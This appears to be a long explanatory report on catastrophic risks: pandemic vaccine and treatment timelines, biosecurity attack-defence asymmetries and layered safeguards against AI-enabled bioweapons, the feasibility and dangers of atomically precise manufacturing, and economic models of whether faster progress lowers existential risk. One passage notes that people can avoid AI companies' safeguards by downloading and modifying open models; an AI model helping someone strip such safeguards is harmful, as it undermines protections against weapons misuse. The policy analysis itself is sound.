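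Making and delivering the vaccines took nearly as long as all the earlier stages together, even though companies started production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. By the time half the world's people had received a first dose, fewer than one in twenty people in low-income countries had.

AI can make some production cheaper. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 ingredient mixtures in six rounds and cut the ingredient cost of a standard protein from $698 to $422 a gram. A vaccine maker with a better recipe could get more doses from the same factory. It would still need the factory, and regulators would have to check that the new recipe was safe.

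### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021, the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. That would cut 226 days from the timetable for Pfizer-BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine. Moderna's main trial alone took longer than 100 days, so speeding up every stage a little would not be enough.

The plan is to do much of the work beforehand by developing and testing a prototype vaccine for each family of viruses that could cause a pandemic. When a new member of the family appeared, researchers would change the part of the vaccine specific to the virus and run a much shorter trial. Regulators already allow something similar for flu vaccines, which manufacturers update every year without repeating the large trials. The approach would work less well against an engineered virus that differed a lot from its natural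 relatives.

The Secretariat that tracks the mission concluded in January 2026 that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Research funding for tests, treatments and vaccines fell again in the 2024 financial year, and several large donors made further cuts in 2025. The United States closed a group of research centres working on antiviral drugs and Project NextGen, which was developing better COVID-19 vaccines. The Secretariat is due to close in March 2027.

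The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat expects AI to shorten development significantly by improving vaccine design and finding new uses for existing drugs. But it is most concerned about the widening gap between what science can do and what political and financial systems make possible. For example, governments took nearly three years to adopt the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025, and eight months later they were still negotiating its annex on sharing pathogen samples and the resulting benefits. In terms of the slack model, AI is shortening the research, while the slower work that follows may be taking longer.

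### Treatments

The quickest useful treatment for COVID-19 was a drug that hospitals already had. RECOVERY, a British trial, enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020. Results announced 89 days later showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. New drugs took longer. US regulators authorised the first antibody treatment in November 2020 and Paxlovid, an antiviral pill, in December 2021, almost two years after scientists published the virus's genome.

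AI could help most by predicting which existing drugs are worth trying, because regulators already know how safe these drugs are and factories already make them. Doctors would still need a trial, because many drugs that looked promising against COVID-19, including hydroxychloroquine, turned out not to help.

Stockpiling antivirals that work against a whole family of viruses would avoid most of the delay, but few such drugs exist. The Secretariat reports that treatments had the steepest funding cuts and that most candidates are still at an early stage. A new Therapeutics Development Coalition hopes to start with drugs for two virus families.

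### Whether attackers have the advantage

In August 2025, Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, compared attack and defence in biology. Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarises the five differences they found, four of which favour the attacker:

- **Speed.** Pathogens multiply by themselves, while people have to develop, test, make and distribute vaccines.
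- **Cost.** Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and defending against it costs billions.
- **Choice.** There are more than 1,500 known human pathogens. An attacker needs only one, and can choose when and where to release it.
- **Failure.** Attackers can try again after a failure, but a single successful attack could be catastrophic.
- **Resources.** Defenders have more money, equipment and open access to science, though this advantage may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

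Speed is probably the most important of these differences, and Chan and colleagues' comparison of viruses and vaccines rests on it. At the peak in mid-2021, health workers around the world gave a little over 40 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine a day. At 40 million a day, giving two doses to eight billion people would take 400 days. The virus has no such limit until it begins to run out of people to infect. If cases started at 1,000 and doubled every five days, they would reach 40 million in about 11 weeks.

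The other differences depend heavily on the type of defence. An attacker's choice of pathogen greatly affects vaccine development but barely affects air filters, which catch any particle of the right size. Respirators and clean air also avoid the problem of speed if people already have them when the outbreak starts. They can stop an outbreak from growing without preventing every infection. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, cutting transmission by two-thirds is enough.

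Defence costs more than attack, but defenders are also much richer. The International Monetary Fund estimated that COVID-19 would cost the world economy more than $12 trillion by 2024. Spending a few billion dollars on respirators and filters would be worthwhile even if it only slightly reduced the chance of another such loss.

These defences do little against diseases that spread through food, water, insects or touch, and an attacker who knew about the defences might choose such a disease. Most people also take off their respirators at home, where they can infect their families. Strong defences could also make a government more willing to attack, as secret vaccination could in the earlier example of a Type-2a vulnerability.

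### Combining the defences

In August 2026, RAND published a strategy of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Axios reports that the measures fall into four groups: managing access to dangerous information, keeping people from getting the materials for a weapon, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring attacks. Steph Guerra, the lead author, calls for a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches".

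Layered safeguards stop more attempts when they don't share a weakness. If three independent safeguards each stop half of all attempts, only one attempt in eight gets past them all. But if the same person or weakness can defeat all three, half still get through. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) gives an example of how one layer can fail: people can avoid a company's safeguards by downloading and modifying open AI models. Screening by DNA suppliers would still apply to those people, since it doesn't depend on which model they used.

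Guerra also proposes tiers of access to biological data, so that only approved scientists could use the datasets most open to misuse. This would slow some legitimate research, including research on defences. An earlier RAND paper, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use in Biology* (2025), ranked possible measures by feasibility as well as impact. Its priorities include filters on the inputs and outputs of biological design tools, better disease monitoring, and stricter enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment.

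RAND treats preparation for outbreaks as a way to deter attacks, since a weapon that would do little damage is less attractive. The Belfer Center at Harvard University organises its recommendations around the same idea, which it calls "deterrence by resilience". This deterrence is most likely to work on governments and groups with political aims. It would do less to discourage someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible and did not mind failing, although the defences would still save lives if that person attacked.

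AI companies have started their own biodefence programmes. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense is intended to speed up defensive work in biology. OpenAI has also invested in Valthos, a start-up that develops software to identify biological threats and adapt treatments to them, and in Red Queen Bio, which designs countermeasures. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important early step in developing many drugs. The company does not offer protein design to the general public in its most capable model, because the same abilities could help someone make a weapon.

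These programmes could be very valuable against a pathogen for which nobody knows how to make a vaccine or a drug. If the pathogen resembles a familiar virus, they would mostly speed up vaccine design, which took Moderna two days for COVID-19.

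## Nanotechnology: atomically precise manufacturing

The dangers of atomically precise manufacturing (APM) depend on whether anyone can build a general-purpose machine for it and how long that would take. Scientists have argued about this since the 1980s, mostly from theory. In 2026 a Canadian company reported experiments that resolve a small part of the question.

### What counts as APM

Most nanotechnology today consists of materials with very small features, such as carbon nanotubes. Manufacturers make them in bulk without choosing where each atom goes. An atomically precise manufacturing (APM) machine would position molecules according to a data file, and its products could be large enough to hold. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, limited its 2015 review to APM and a closely related idea because it knew of no argument that other kinds of nanotechnology could cause a global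 catastrophe.

Two existing techniques each meet some of the requirements of atomically precise manufacturing (APM). In DNA origami, chemists choose DNA sequences that fold themselves into a planned shape. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) reports that a typical flat piece has around 200 points where chemists can attach something, spread over 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres. That is one point every six or seven nanometres, whereas APM needs to position molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre. But chemists can make a trillion copies of a piece in one small batch.

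Scanning probe microscopes are far more precise but build only one structure at a time. They use an extremely sharp tip to image a surface and push atoms around on it. In 1989, IBM researchers used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. APM would need to match the microscope's precision while making as many structures at once as a DNA batch.

Experts disagree about which technique is the better starting point. Drexler, who originated the idea of APM, favours the "soft" route through proteins and DNA, as did the physicist Richard Jones. But Jones doubted that soft machines could build hard ones, which Drexler's route requires. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, was more enthusiastic about the "hard" route through scanning probes.

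### How a nanofactory would work

Drexler described the design in *Nanosystems* (1992). A tiny machine holds a molecular tool with a reactive fragment at its end and presses the fragment against a chosen spot on the workpiece. The fragment bonds to the workpiece and stays there when the machine pulls the tool away. Chemists call this mechanosynthesis. Other machines join the resulting pieces into larger parts, and larger machines assemble those into a finished product, which can be another factory.

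Heat makes this difficult, because molecules at room temperature never keep still. If a support of stiffness k holds the tool, the tool typically strays from its intended position by:

√(k_B × T / k)

Here T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, a support with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre lets the tool stray by about 0.02 nanometres. A support a hundred times softer lets it stray by 0.2 nanometres, more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. This is why Drexler's mature designs use stiff, diamond-like materials instead of proteins.

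Small machines can also work very fast, because their parts have less far to travel. If a part moves at speed v over a distance L, the number of cycles per second is roughly:

f = v / L

Shrinking a machine to a tenth of its length lets each kilogram of machinery produce ten times as much. The smaller machine weighs a thousandth as much and handles parts a thousandth as heavy, but it does so ten times as often because its moving parts travel a tenth as far at the same speed. They can keep the same speed because the stress inside a moving part depends on its speed and density, not its size. At one metre per second, an arm that moves one metre completes about one movement a second, while an arm that moves 100 nanometres completes about ten million.

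Drexler's target is at least a million operations per second for each device. At a million per second, one device placing one carbon atom per operation would need about 1.6 trillion years to make a kilogram of material. Making it in 10,000 seconds (just under three hours), as Drexler proposes, would take about five million billion devices.

Nobody could build that many one by one, so the design depends on machines that build more machines. Drexler thought a production system could double itself in under 10,000 seconds. At that rate, a single device would multiply into enough of them after 52 doublings, or about six days.

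Living cells show that at least some kinds of atomically precise manufacturing are possible, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins small molecules in an exact order, and some bacteria can reproduce in twenty minutes. Cells are much weaker evidence that a factory could work without water and make stiff materials, computers or engines, since no organism does that.

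### Smalley's objections and Drexler's answers

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley argued that a machine would need to control both the atom it was placing and the dozen or so atoms around the reaction. This would require many "fingers", which would not all fit because they would also be made of atoms. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which the atom bonds to the machine's finger and cannot be released.

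Drexler answered that his machines would not need such fingers. An enzyme brings two molecules together in the right position, and the ordinary forces between atoms complete the reaction. In *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley replied that enzymes need water, and that chemistry that works only in water cannot produce silicon crystals or steel. Without something like an enzyme, he argued, pushing two molecules together would rarely produce the intended reaction. Drexler said that his factories would use neither water nor enzymes, and that a machine could determine the reaction by controlling where the molecules met.

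They were partly arguing about different machines. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had described tiny mobile "assemblers" that could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. By the time of this exchange, he was defending factories with fixed machinery and a limited range of products. No one Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested the exchange had settled whether APM was feasible.

Smalley's objection is most serious as a claim that too few kinds of reactions would work. Even if some reactions work as Drexler expects, a factory needs reactions that can make all its parts, including new tools. Moriarty also thought mechanosynthesis would work only with a limited range of materials.

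At the request of Congress, the US National Research Council examined Drexler's work in four pages of its 2006 review of American nanotechnology research. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but did not consider them a reliable guide to what a factory could do. It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. It spent only two pages on the matter, mostly on the older idea of mobile assemblers.

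### The attempt to build with diamond

In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to develop mechanosynthesis with diamond. Almost all of its members worked on theory. In a 2004 paper, Freitas, Merkle and colleagues simulated a tool that would place pairs of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The version with germanium atoms at its tip failed to leave the carbon behind in four out of five simulations, although it worked reliably in a later, more detailed simulation. Freitas and Merkle's team also found that two of the tools would fuse if their tips met, and that a tool could ruin itself by tearing hydrogen atoms off its neighbour.

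Moriarty, who had criticised the idea in detail, agreed to test it in his laboratory. His team spent about ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images. When a probe loses its sharp end by touching silicon, researchers can often repair it on the spot, but on diamond the team had to move it to a piece of metal to repair it, then bring it back. The team switched to silicon and used mechanical force to flip pairs of surface atoms back and forth.

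The theorists had spent years refining tools for a surface that experimenters could barely see. This is a good reason to distrust any forecast based only on designs, including those made by AI. Mechanosynthesis may still be possible, and the obstacle that ended the diamond work was specific to diamond.

### What the 2026 experiments achieved

The work continued at Nanofactory Corporation, which became CBN Nano Technologies when the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, according to a biographical note in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. Freitas and Merkle both took part in the experiments that CBN Nano Technologies reported in 2026.

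The company inverted the usual microscope, which holds one sharp tip above a flat surface. In its version, many tall molecules stand on the surface and a flat silicon chip hangs above them. Each molecule can image the chip and serve as a tool for building on it. An iodine atom covers the reactive end of each tool until the operators need that tool, which prevents the kind of accidental reaction that the diamond simulations predicted.

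In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed pairs of carbon atoms on a hydrogen-covered chip. They worked in a vacuum at 4 kelvin (−269°C), where thermal motion is about a ninth as large as at room temperature.

The researchers first removed two hydrogen atoms to create a pair of reactive spots. Then they uncovered a tool, switched off the voltage and moved the chip towards the tool in steps of 0.05 nanometres, until the carbon pair on the tool bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the chip back, the bond between the carbon and the tool broke, and the free end of the carbon pair attached to the second spot.

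This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. Cowie and colleagues made an X from nine pairs of carbon atoms. They also attached new pairs to pairs already on the surface, making four-atom chains that nobody had reported before. Building two of these chains side by side took four placements, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so a complete sequence would succeed about 70% of the time.

In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon and shortened the legs that hold it to the surface. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the less extreme temperature of 77 kelvin. They used it to remove about ten atoms in an L shape and to clean up a stray atom,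 an early form of error correction. Thanabalasingam, Barrera and colleagues (2026) reported reproducibly removing hydrogen atoms with a similar tool.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that mechanical motion can't direct a chemical reaction. For at least one fragment and one kind of surface, Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems did not prevent the reaction. The results are little evidence about the range of reactions a factory would need. The two main papers are also preprints from a company that hopes to sell the technology and keeps its data private, so independent replication would be valuable.

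The error rate is still far too high to build a machine. If each placement succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing N placements without a mistake is p^N.

| Success rate per placement | Placements with an even chance of no mistake |
|---|---|
| 93% | About 10 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.99% | 6,900 |
| All but 1 in 10 billion | 6.9 billion |

A device that placed a million atoms a second and copied itself in 10,000 seconds would contain about ten billion atoms. Unless it could tolerate or repair mistakes, it would need an error rate close to the one in the last row. Even 163 consecutive successes can't rule out a failure rate of about 2%.

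The experiments are also slow. The operators took a new image after each small step towards the surface, and each tool could donate only one carbon pair. Even if each placement took only a minute, Drexler's target rate would be 60 million times as fast. Nobody has yet used this method to build a moving part, let alone a machine that builds another machine.

### What AI adds to the design

In 1981, Drexler proposed that designed proteins could become the first molecular machines and then help to build better ones. Protein design turned out to be much harder than he had hoped. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he argues that AI has removed this obstacle, because AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape and other models can propose new proteins that meet a given specification. He expects design to be the bottleneck in later stages too, and AI to determine how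 fast they advance.

Drexler's argument is strongest for the first stage, because once AI has designed a protein, a laboratory can order the DNA and have bacteria make it within weeks. No organism makes diamond-like gears, so somebody would have to work out the chemistry for making each part. AI also has no collection of working diamond machine parts to learn from, whereas AlphaFold could learn from known protein shapes.

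Drexler points out that existing software can easily simulate nanoscale machinery, but predicting how a part will move is easier than predicting which of its bonds will break. In Cowie and colleagues' experiment, success depended on the carbon's bond to the tool breaking before its bond to the silicon. They calculated that the strengths of the two bonds were within about 1% of each other, too close to predict confidently which would break first, and only the experiment showed that the bond to the tool usually does. A better simulation might have predicted this, but the prediction would still have had to be checked by experiment.

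Once the parts are synthesized, they have to be assembled. Proteins in water assemble by drifting around until they meet molecules they fit, which gets harder to control as the number of different parts grows. A factory would need to pick up each part, orient it correctly and fasten it in place.

Errors would accumulate at every stage. Cells limit them by checking and repairing their work. They copy DNA with about one mistake in a billion letters or fewer, while ribosomes, which check less thoroughly, make a mistake every few thousand steps. AI could help design such checks for a nanofactory, but the checks would need their own machinery, which would also have to work.

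Shvydun and colleagues call scaling up a huge barrier, because a larger structure has more places to fail. AI could help by running many microscopes day and night. Blue and colleagues suggest that machine learning could recognise a tool's state from an image, which would save operators some work. But even a million automated microscopes, each placing one atom a second, would take more than a trillion years to assemble a kilogram of carbon.

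Drexler accepts that a long chain of development remains, from protein systems through several more generations of materials and devices. They have to come one after another because each supplies the tools for the next. Suppose there are six generations, each taking five years at today's pace, including one year of physical construction and testing. If AI did everything else instantly, the thirty years would shrink to six. If superhuman AI needed only a year or two in total, as Cotra guesses, each generation would have to take two to four months. That might be enough for proteins, but in the diamond experiments, just trying to get a clear picture took longer than that.

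### Runaway machines

The most famous danger is "grey goo", in which tiny machines consume the living world to make copies of themselves. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a machine that copied itself every thousand seconds. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion machines. If they did not run out of raw material, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

Bacteria multiply almost as fast as hypothetical self-replicating machines, but they don't consume the planet because they run out of food, poison their surroundings or get eaten. A machine that ran on sunlight and common materials, and that nothing could eat, might escape some of these limits. It would still need to collect energy, extract the right elements, get rid of heat and carry its own instructions, all within something the size of a cell.

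Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that a factory needs none of these abilities. Its machines can be bolted in place, like those in a car plant, and depend on an outside supply of purified chemicals, power and instructions. Such a factory could build a second factory on its owner's command, but neither could survive in the wild. Adding that ability would make the machinery more complicated and less productive, so a manufacturer would have no reason to do it.

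This convincingly answers the fear of an accident. It does not rule out somebody building such a replicator on purpose, and Phoenix thinks someone will probably try eventually. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the possibility that people could also use APM to make non-biological viruses or mirror-image bacteria against which the immune system has little defence. But Drexler and Phoenix both expect other dangers from APM to arrive first.

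### Cheap weapons and arms races

Even an ordinary nanofactory would be dangerous if it could make weapons. Open Philanthropy was especially concerned about new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. At Drexler's rates, a one-kilogram factory that made only more factories could grow to about a thousand tonnes in 56 hours, given enough power and raw material. The automated economy in Binder's model doubles about once a year, so it would need about twenty years to grow by the same factor. A factory could also make and test a new design on the spot, which would shorten the development of weapons as well as their production.

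Some existing controls would still work. A nanofactory rearranges atoms but can't turn one element into another, so someone with a thousand printed centrifuges would still need to obtain uranium. Restricting materials wouldn't stop someone from printing drones made mostly of carbon and silicon, because both elements are easy to get.

Drexler suggests building factories that can make only a limited range of products, none of them weapons. This could stop ordinary buyers from making weapons if nobody managed to remove the limits. It would not restrain a government or company that designed its own factory.

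Governments could also become dangerous to one another, even if no private person ever owned a factory. If production doubled every 10,000 seconds, a country that started one day before its rival would have 400 times the rival's capacity, as long as neither ran short of power or materials. Each might therefore feel pressure to strike before the other got ahead, which Bostrom calls a Type-2a vulnerability. Phoenix suggested that one country might use force to stop another from getting advanced APM.

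Arms control would also be difficult. Inspectors can look for a uranium enrichment plant because it is large and needs unusual equipment, but a nanofactory might fit in a cupboard. A country could also dismantle almost all of its nanofactories and replace them within days of leaving a treaty.

### Whether to prepare now

The 2026 experiments fit MacAskill and Moorhouse's view that most preparation for nanotechnology can wait, since a technique that places 18 atoms on a surface is still very far from atomically precise manufacturing. Drexler himself calls his article a "heads-up" and thinks advances in robotics and automated research will matter more.

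People would also probably see APM coming. In 2015, Drexler and Phoenix thought that heavy investment and agreement on a route might produce a consequential form of it within a decade. The other three experts Open Philanthropy interviewed expected it later. But they broadly agreed that someone watching the field closely would be very unlikely to be surprised, unless a government developed it in secret.

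That judgement applied to research at a human pace. If the warning signs would normally appear ten years before the first dangerous factory, research at ten times today's pace would leave one year, which is too short to negotiate a treaty and barely long enough to train an expert.

The possibility that atomically precise manufacturing (APM) arrives early is the best argument for having a few people work on strategy now. Very little good work exists, so even two or three researchers would be a large increase. Some of the work also has to happen in order, because nobody can draft useful rules before deciding which capabilities they should cover. Even a 2% chance of dangerous APM by 2040 would justify the small cost of a few salaries, though not a large inspection agency.

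Preparation could also backfire by attracting attention to the technology. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field, so a single billionaire or defence ministry could speed it up. A report describing the fastest route to a nanofactory, or its military uses, might prompt one of them to do so. Researchers could keep such findings private, but fewer people could then spot their mistakes.

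Monitoring progress toward atomically precise manufacturing is safer than publishing a roadmap to it. Shvydun and colleagues criticize much of the literature for jumping to extreme scenarios and neglecting the techniques in between. Early signs of progress would appear in those techniques. Important signs would include reliable placement at room temperature, error rates below one in a thousand, tools that machines can reload and reuse, and large numbers of probes working in parallel. A molecular machine that built a working copy of any of its own parts would be a much more serious sign. Governments could decide in advance which of these signs should trigger talks on inspection, and begin those talks before any factories were built.

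## Whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk

Faster progress could lower total risk even if it leaves less warning before each dangerous technology. Nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens threaten people until good defences exist, and a society that advances quickly may develop those defences sooner. The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, make the strongest case for speed on this basis in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). They argue that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth improves both safety and living standards.

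Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner would not count it if the survivors recovered.

### Spending less time in danger

The hazard rate is the chance of a catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rates of all the years in a period gives the cumulative risk, X. The probability of a catastrophe during the period is then:

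1 − e^(−X)

When X is small, this probability is almost the same as X.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished two sources of danger. State risk, such as the chance that somebody launches the existing nuclear missiles, accumulates with each year spent at a given level of technology. Transition risk comes from introducing a new technology and doesn't depend on how long the technology is then used. The Manhattan Project's physicists considered a transition risk when they asked whether the first nuclear test would set fire to the atmosphere.

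An earlier version of the paper, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), starts with state risk alone. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, which covers protective knowledge as well as dangerous knowledge. A society might know both how to engineer a virus and how to detect one, for example. If it spends t₁ years at a level with hazard rate δ₁, t₂ years at the next level, and so on, its cumulative risk is:

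X = δ₁t₁ + δ₂t₂ + δ₃t₃ + …

Moving twice as fast halves the time spent at every level and leaves the hazard rates unchanged, so it halves X.

Suppose the hazard rate averages 0.2% a year over the next hundred years' worth of progress. At today's pace, X, the hazard rate added up over time, is 0.2, and the probability of catastrophe is about 18%. If people make the same progress in ten years at the same annual hazard rate, X is 0.02 and the probability is about 2%.

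People living through faster progress might well feel less safe. If the same advances raised the yearly hazard rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, the rate would triple within a decade instead of a century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can raise yearly risk in the short run, but their claim is about total risk over time.

In this model, a society that stopped advancing forever at a technology level with an annual hazard rate of 0.2% would have an 86% chance of catastrophe within a thousand years, and the probability would keep rising towards 100%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a shock that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If such shocks kept recurring, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

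### The safest speed

Transition risk, the danger from research itself, complicates this result. If each new technology carries a fixed risk however quickly people develop it, speed doesn't change the total transition risk, since the same technologies arrive either way. But developing several dangerous technologies at once could be worse than developing them one after another, because regulators would have less time for each and nobody could apply the lessons of the first accident to the next project.

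Suppose the yearly transition hazard rises with the square of the speed of progress, s, where s = 1 is today's pace. At double speed, the yearly hazard is four times as high but the journey takes half as long, so the total transition risk doubles. Cumulative risk is then:

X = a/s + b × s

Here a is the total state risk of making the journey at today's pace, and b is the total transition risk at that pace. X is lowest where the two terms are equal, at s = √(a/b). If a = 0.2, the safest speed is ten times today's when b = 0.002 and about three times today's when b = 0.02.

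The table gives the probability of catastrophe over a hundred years' worth of progress, with a fixed at 0.2.

| Speed | b = 0.002 | b = 0.02 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 18% | 20% | 33% |
| 3 times | 7% | 12% | 49% |
| 10 times | 4% | 20% | 87% |
| 30 times | 6% | 45% | Over 99% |

A tenfold acceleration can cut total risk by more than three-quarters, leave it unchanged or raise it disastrously, depending on how today's transition hazard (b) compares with today's state hazard (a). Speeding up by a factor of k lowers total risk only if b is less than a/k, so a tenfold acceleration lowers it only if the transition hazard is less than a tenth of the state hazard.

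Nobody has measured b. The three columns assume a yearly transition hazard of one in 50,000, one in 5,000 and one in 500 at today's pace. Even at one in 500, humanity would have had an 85% chance of getting through the eighty years after 1945 without such a catastrophe, so its survival is weak evidence for choosing between the columns. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the split between the two kinds of hazard as an adjustable parameter.

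It is also an assumption that the yearly transition hazard rises with the square of speed. If it rose with the cube, the safest speed for b = 0.002 would fall from ten times today's pace to less than four times. If it rose only in proportion to speed, going faster would always reduce total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this exponent ζ and leave its value open. History offers little guidance, because technology in the richest economies has advanced at a fairly steady rate for more than a century, and nobody has seen how risk responds to a tenfold change in speed.

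2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, quotes the 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper on a transition hazard that rises more than proportionally with speed. They write that the safest growth rate may then be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". This rules out stopping forever but not slowing down, because the safest speed is below today's whenever b is larger than a. 2PM nevertheless concludes that risk is "outrun", omitting this crucial condition.

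### Why richer societies might be safer

The model so far gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by arguing that people become more willing to pay for safety as they get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and their life and future are worth more to them. Economists use a number, γ, to describe how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. If γ is 1.5, an extra dollar is worth an eighth as much to someone who consumes four times as much.

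In the 2024 version, a planner decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety, by banning risky products, for instance, or paying for disease monitoring. The hazard rate is:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which determines how much people could consume, and x is the share they actually consume. The constant δ̄ sets the scale. A positive α means technology makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same, and β measures how strongly sacrificing consumption reduces the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume β is larger than α, so people could always lower the hazard rate by spending all the gains from new technology on safety.

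A poor society puts all its gains into consumption, and the hazard rate rises. Once it is rich enough, it starts spending on safety, and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists proposed for pollution. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, and they think the evidence supports a value above 1.

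Their illustrative simulation starts in 1949 and sets the hazard rate at about 0.1% a year in 2024. The rate peaks around the middle of this century, and the probability of surviving from 2024 onwards is about 65%. A sudden leap ten years ahead in 2024 would raise that probability by only 0.7 percentage points, because it would skip only ten years of risk, at roughly 0.1% a year. If the leap itself carried more than about a 1.1% chance of catastrophe, it would lower the probability of survival overall.

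A permanent acceleration lowers risk much more. The hazard rate in the simulation eventually falls by 0.4% a year, so most of the risk comes in the centuries after the peak. If the whole path ran ten times as fast, cumulative risk would drop from 0.43 to 0.043, and the chance of survival would rise to at least 96%. It could be higher because people who expect a richer future have more reason to protect it and would start paying for safety sooner.

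Some evidence supports the idea that societies become safer as they grow richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that the data are consistent with models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth. Works in Progress' *Securing posterity* draws a comparison with pollution, which can rise and then fall as countries grow richer. But pollution has not always followed this pattern. Sulphur dioxide emissions in the United States have fallen by more than 90% since 1980, whereas the world's carbon dioxide emissions were still rising in the 2020s. People who pay to clean up local smoke breathe the cleaner air themselves, but a country that cuts its carbon emissions gets only a small share of the benefit. Protection against human extinction is like cutting carbon emissions in this respect, so wealth alone may not lead governments to spend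 enough on it.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it to advance. In his model, they can stop at any time, keep their gains and face no further danger. Today, a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in that year.

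A planner should continue as long as another year's growth is worth more than that year's 1% risk of extinction. A modest change in γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, turns a very reckless policy into a fairly cautious one. If γ is 1, the planner should continue for 40 years, by which time people are about 55 times as rich and the cumulative risk of extinction has reached one in three. If γ is 2, the planner should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the cumulative risk is about 4%.

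*AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, notes that Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. Longer lives are valuable in the same way as avoiding death, so unlike extra consumption, they don't become less valuable as people get richer.

Jones asks how far technology should advance, and in his model the speed of progress barely matters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that his assumptions are equivalent to setting ζ to 1, which means each advance carries the same risk however quickly it comes. Under these assumptions, faster progress doesn't change the total risk of reaching a given level of technology, but stopping early avoids the risk from further advances.

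They object to the assumption that a society is perfectly safe once it stops. Suppose people in Jones's cautious case stopped after four and a half years but still faced a state hazard of 0.1% a year from weapons that already existed. Over the next century, their total risk from those weapons would be almost 10%, more than twice the risk they had accepted from AI. Going further would help only if it lowered the state hazard.

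### The time of perils

For humanity to survive indefinitely, the hazard rate has to fall towards zero. Some writers on existential risk think the present is a dangerous period that will be followed by a much safer one. They call it the "time of perils", an idea associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the hazard rate instead stayed at 0.2% a year, humanity's chance of surviving ten thousand years would be about two in a billion.

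The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect a safer period in the future. He points out that if every future century is as dangerous as this one, removing all of this century's risk gains, on average, only about one extra century's worth of value, because the danger returns in the next. The claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically important therefore depends on the danger being temporary.

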